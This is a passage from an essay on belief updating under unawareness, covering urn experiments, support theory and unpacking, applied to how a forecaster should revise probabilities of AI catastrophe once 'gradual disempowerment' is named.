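The students were right to keep the ratio in the first experiment, because all the old balls were still in the urn and the new ones gave no information about them. Becker and colleagues make the same point with an urn that someone believes to hold 50 black and 50 white marbles. She should still think black and white equally likely, however many red marbles she sees added. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow the rule where it is clearly correct, but it can't show that they would be right to follow it elsewhere.

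When registering a follow-up in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, Becker (2023) acknowledges a further difficulty. If the rule predicts that ratios won't change, people who follow it look just like people who haven't thought about the ratios at all. In the follow-up, 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the contents might change after a certain draw. Half of them also knew that a changed urn would contain five equally common colours. Someone who is reasoning should eventually drop the old ratios here.

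The published article, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), by the same five researchers, reports that people stay close to reverse Bayesianism when the new world contains elements of the old one. If a change of regime is possible, they eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one. Whether people keep the ratios between their old probabilities therefore seems to depend on whether they have reason to think the old evidence still applies.

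The first experiment matches the forecaster's situation only if gradual disempowerment lay outside all three outcomes on her old list, so that it comes in from elsewhere, as the new balls did. Targeted transfer would need a different experiment. Suppose the students had been drawing balls under a dim lamp, and the experimenter switched on a better one and showed them that some of the "red" balls were orange. The students should then split their red estimate between red and orange and leave their blue and green estimates unchanged. Shrinking all three in proportion would be a mistake. Becker and colleagues didn't test this case, or one in which people have to work out for themselves which kind of discovery they have made, as the forecaster does.

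The students also saw the new prize and knew that it was now in the urn, while the forecaster has only learned that gradual disempowerment might happen.

### Whether awareness changes attitudes to risk

Karni and Vierø also take as an axiom that a discovery leaves a person's attitude to risk unchanged. If people's attitudes changed, the model would be wrong about them even if they kept the same ratios between their earlier probabilities.

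Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, had participants choose repeatedly between a sure amount and a lottery, in three phases. The first and last phases were the same for everyone, but in the middle phase five groups faced different lotteries. One group had an ordinary lottery and another had a lottery with unknown probabilities. The other three had lotteries with hidden outcomes. One of these groups knew how many outcomes were hidden, one knew only that some were, and one didn't know that any were. If exposure to hidden outcomes changes people's attitude to risk, the groups should choose differently in the last phase.

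Schipper reports that one experiment found no change distinguishable from chance. He notes that participants learned only of extra outcomes in some lotteries, and he doubts that the result carries over to discoveries that transform how a person sees things. He also lists a 2023 experiment by Araujo and Piermont as a test of the same assumption.

In *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (2015), people who had very incomplete knowledge of the possible outcomes in earlier rounds were less likely to choose high-variance lotteries later. If reading about gradual disempowerment makes people similarly cautious, a donor might give more to AI safety without changing her probabilities, so her donations would be a poor guide to them.

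Becker and colleagues found responses closer to optimism. Students who had been warned about new balls asked for about 135 to 138 tokens to give up a draw from the original urn, while those who knew it contained two prizes asked for 110. The researchers interpret this as hope outweighing fear, though they note that people generally ask higher selling prices for more uncertain prospects. All the prizes were gains, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to possibilities that are mostly bad.

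### How much room people leave for the unlisted

In the first experiment, the students' probabilities didn't have to add up to 100 percent, so anyone who suspected that the urn contained another prize could leave some probability unassigned. Before the new urn appeared, 327 of the 344 students gave the two known prizes a total of exactly 100 percent. This was reasonable for those who had heard that there were only two prizes. But 182 of the 193 students who had received the warning did the same, and 158 of them still left nothing unassigned after the surprise.

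The students in the second experiment had to enter a number for "other", and their numbers were large. Even after 30 draws, about a third of them still expected another colour. Just before a fourth colour appeared, the average estimate for "other" was about 20 marbles in the first urn and 13 in the last. The missing colour was probably most often one with 12 marbles, since rare colours tend to turn up last. So these students left enough room for what they hadn't seen when asked about it directly. The experiments differ in other ways, but this suggests that whether people leave room depends a good deal on whether the question has a space for it, which the forecaster's list did not.

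Adding a line for "other" doesn't always solve the problem. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how people judge a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that won't start. Some people saw a tree with some branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "other", so the probability of "other" should have risen by the total probability of the missing branches. People raised it by too little and gave the rest to the causes they could see.

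The marble task may have been easier because the students kept seeing new colours, which reminded them that there might be more. A diagram of car trouble gives no such reminder. A list of AI catastrophes is more like the diagram, because nobody has seen a series of AI catastrophes that included one missing from the list.

The fault-tree result is also relevant to the version of the forecaster's list with an entry for "other AI catastrophe". That entry was too small to include gradual disempowerment at 0.10. If people routinely give such entries too little probability, she has some reason to raise hers, whatever she thinks of the arguments for gradual disempowerment.

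### Support theory and the effect of naming

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in 1994, which they called *support theory*. They held that people judge the probability of a *description* of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which depends on how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

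s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Splitting a description into parts tends to increase its support. "A fuel problem" brings less to mind than "an empty tank, a blocked fuel line, a broken pump or some other fuel problem", although the two cover the same cases. Psychologists call this *unpacking*.

Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the second experiment. When a new colour appears, the old estimate for "other" splits into one for that colour and one for any further colours. If the students had learned nothing else, the two should have added up to the old estimate, but they added up to more every time. Before the fourth colour appeared in the first urn, the average estimate for "other" was 19.6 marbles. Afterwards the students gave the new colour about 8.8 and "other" 18.6, for a total of 27.4. The 2022 version of their paper describes this as virtually adding the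 new colour on top. It also cites a 2013 study by Sonnemann and colleagues, on prices in laboratory and real markets, as finding the same effect where people had nothing to learn.

Becker and colleagues call this a violation of rationality, but part of the increase is probably sensible, because drawing a new colour is evidence that there were more unseen marbles than one had thought. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) discusses a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. After T draws, the probability that the next marble has a new colour is 1/(T + 1), and the probability of each known colour is the number of times it has come up, divided by T + 1. After four draws, a new colour has a probability of 1/5. If the fifth marble does have a new colour, that colour now gets 1/6 and any further new colour also gets 1/6, for a total of 1/3, which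 is 1.67 times the earlier 1/5.

Under De Morgan's rule, this multiple is 1.33 if the new colour comes on the second draw and rises towards 2 as the draws go on. The students' average multiples were between 1.2 and 1.5 for the second colour and about 2.3 for the fourth. Becker and colleagues interpret this rise as bias because they think learning should matter less as the draws go on. But the multiple also rises under De Morgan's rule, and Schipper shows that the rule obeys reverse Bayesianism. The students may have overshot a little, but the rise in their multiples is weaker evidence of unpacking than it first appears.

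The forecaster hasn't drawn anything, so she can't justify adding one probability on top of another in the same way. If her total rises only because she has named a path she had already counted, the increase is an error.

### What this predicts for AI risk

Awkwardly, support theory can predict exactly the same probabilities for her as proportional shrinkage. Suppose her support for each old outcome equals her old credence: 0.20 for takeover, 0.05 for misuse and 0.75 for no catastrophe. Naming gradual disempowerment adds support of 0.111 and leaves the other support unchanged, so the total becomes 1.111. Dividing each outcome's support by this total shrinks the old probabilities proportionally and raises her total risk from 0.25 to 0.325.

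A person can shrink the old probabilities proportionally without following any rule about ratios. This happens if she finds the new scenario plausible, forgets to subtract any probability from the outcomes that used to include it, and then scales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Unchanged ratios therefore don't show whether she reasoned carefully or was swayed by the description.

Whether she made a mistake depends on what her old numbers covered. If her 0.25 already covered AI catastrophe "however caused", the extra 0.075 comes from the wording alone. If she had counted the gradual futures under "no AI catastrophe", she moved in the right direction but not quite far enough.

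The fault-tree study suggests how her old credences could have been wrong. Suppose that with a complete list she would have given 0.18, 0.045, 0.675 and, for gradual disempowerment, 0.10. Leaving gradual disempowerment off the list and sharing its 0.10 among the others in proportion gives her old credences of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. On this account, they were too high because the list was too short, and proportional shrinkage corrects the error. If she had instead given the missing 0.10 to the most similar entry, takeover, then targeted transfer would correct it.

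Support theory would also explain why AI Impacts got a higher median answer when it asked about catastrophe caused by loss of control than when it asked about catastrophe more broadly. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, though different groups answered the two questions.

The forecaster can check for the effect of unpacking by dividing the good futures as finely as the bad ones. She has listed three ways for things to go badly and only one, "no AI catastrophe", for them to go well. She could split that one into futures where governments limit what AI may decide, where workers and voters successfully resist, where progress stalls, and where people hand over a great deal to AI and are better off for it. Naming gradual disempowerment raised the support for catastrophe by 44 percent, from 0.25 to 0.361. If listing the good futures raises their support by 44 percent too,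 her total risk returns to 0.25. If their support rises much less, that may reflect a real difference in plausibility, or she may have spent more time reading about disasters.

This still doesn't show which of her totals is more accurate. One can count the marbles in an urn or car repairs at a garage, but there is nothing to count for civilizations. Schipper notes that people who study existential risk seem open to arguments about imaginary urns, even though humanity's short written history offers limited data on what it might draw next. Students in the laboratory could also learn from 20 or 30 draws from urns with fixed contents, whereas the forecaster's possibilities overlap, have uncertain definitions and depend on what people do after reading about them. Becker and colleagues say that their surprises were easy to understand and fit into existing beliefs, and they suggest testing more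 complex ones.

Researchers could get closer with forecasting questions that resolve within a year or so, such as whether a large company will lose control of one of its automated systems. They could give half of the forecasters the question in general terms and the other half the same question with a list of ways it might happen, leaving a plausible cause off some of the lists until halfway through. The comparison would show how much naming a cause raises the total probability, which earlier estimates people lower to make room for it, and whether their forecasts get better or worse. Good scores on such questions would still be weak evidence about the chance of losing control of civilization, but the results would at least show whether the people who give these estimates tend to leave too much or too little room for what they haven't thought of.
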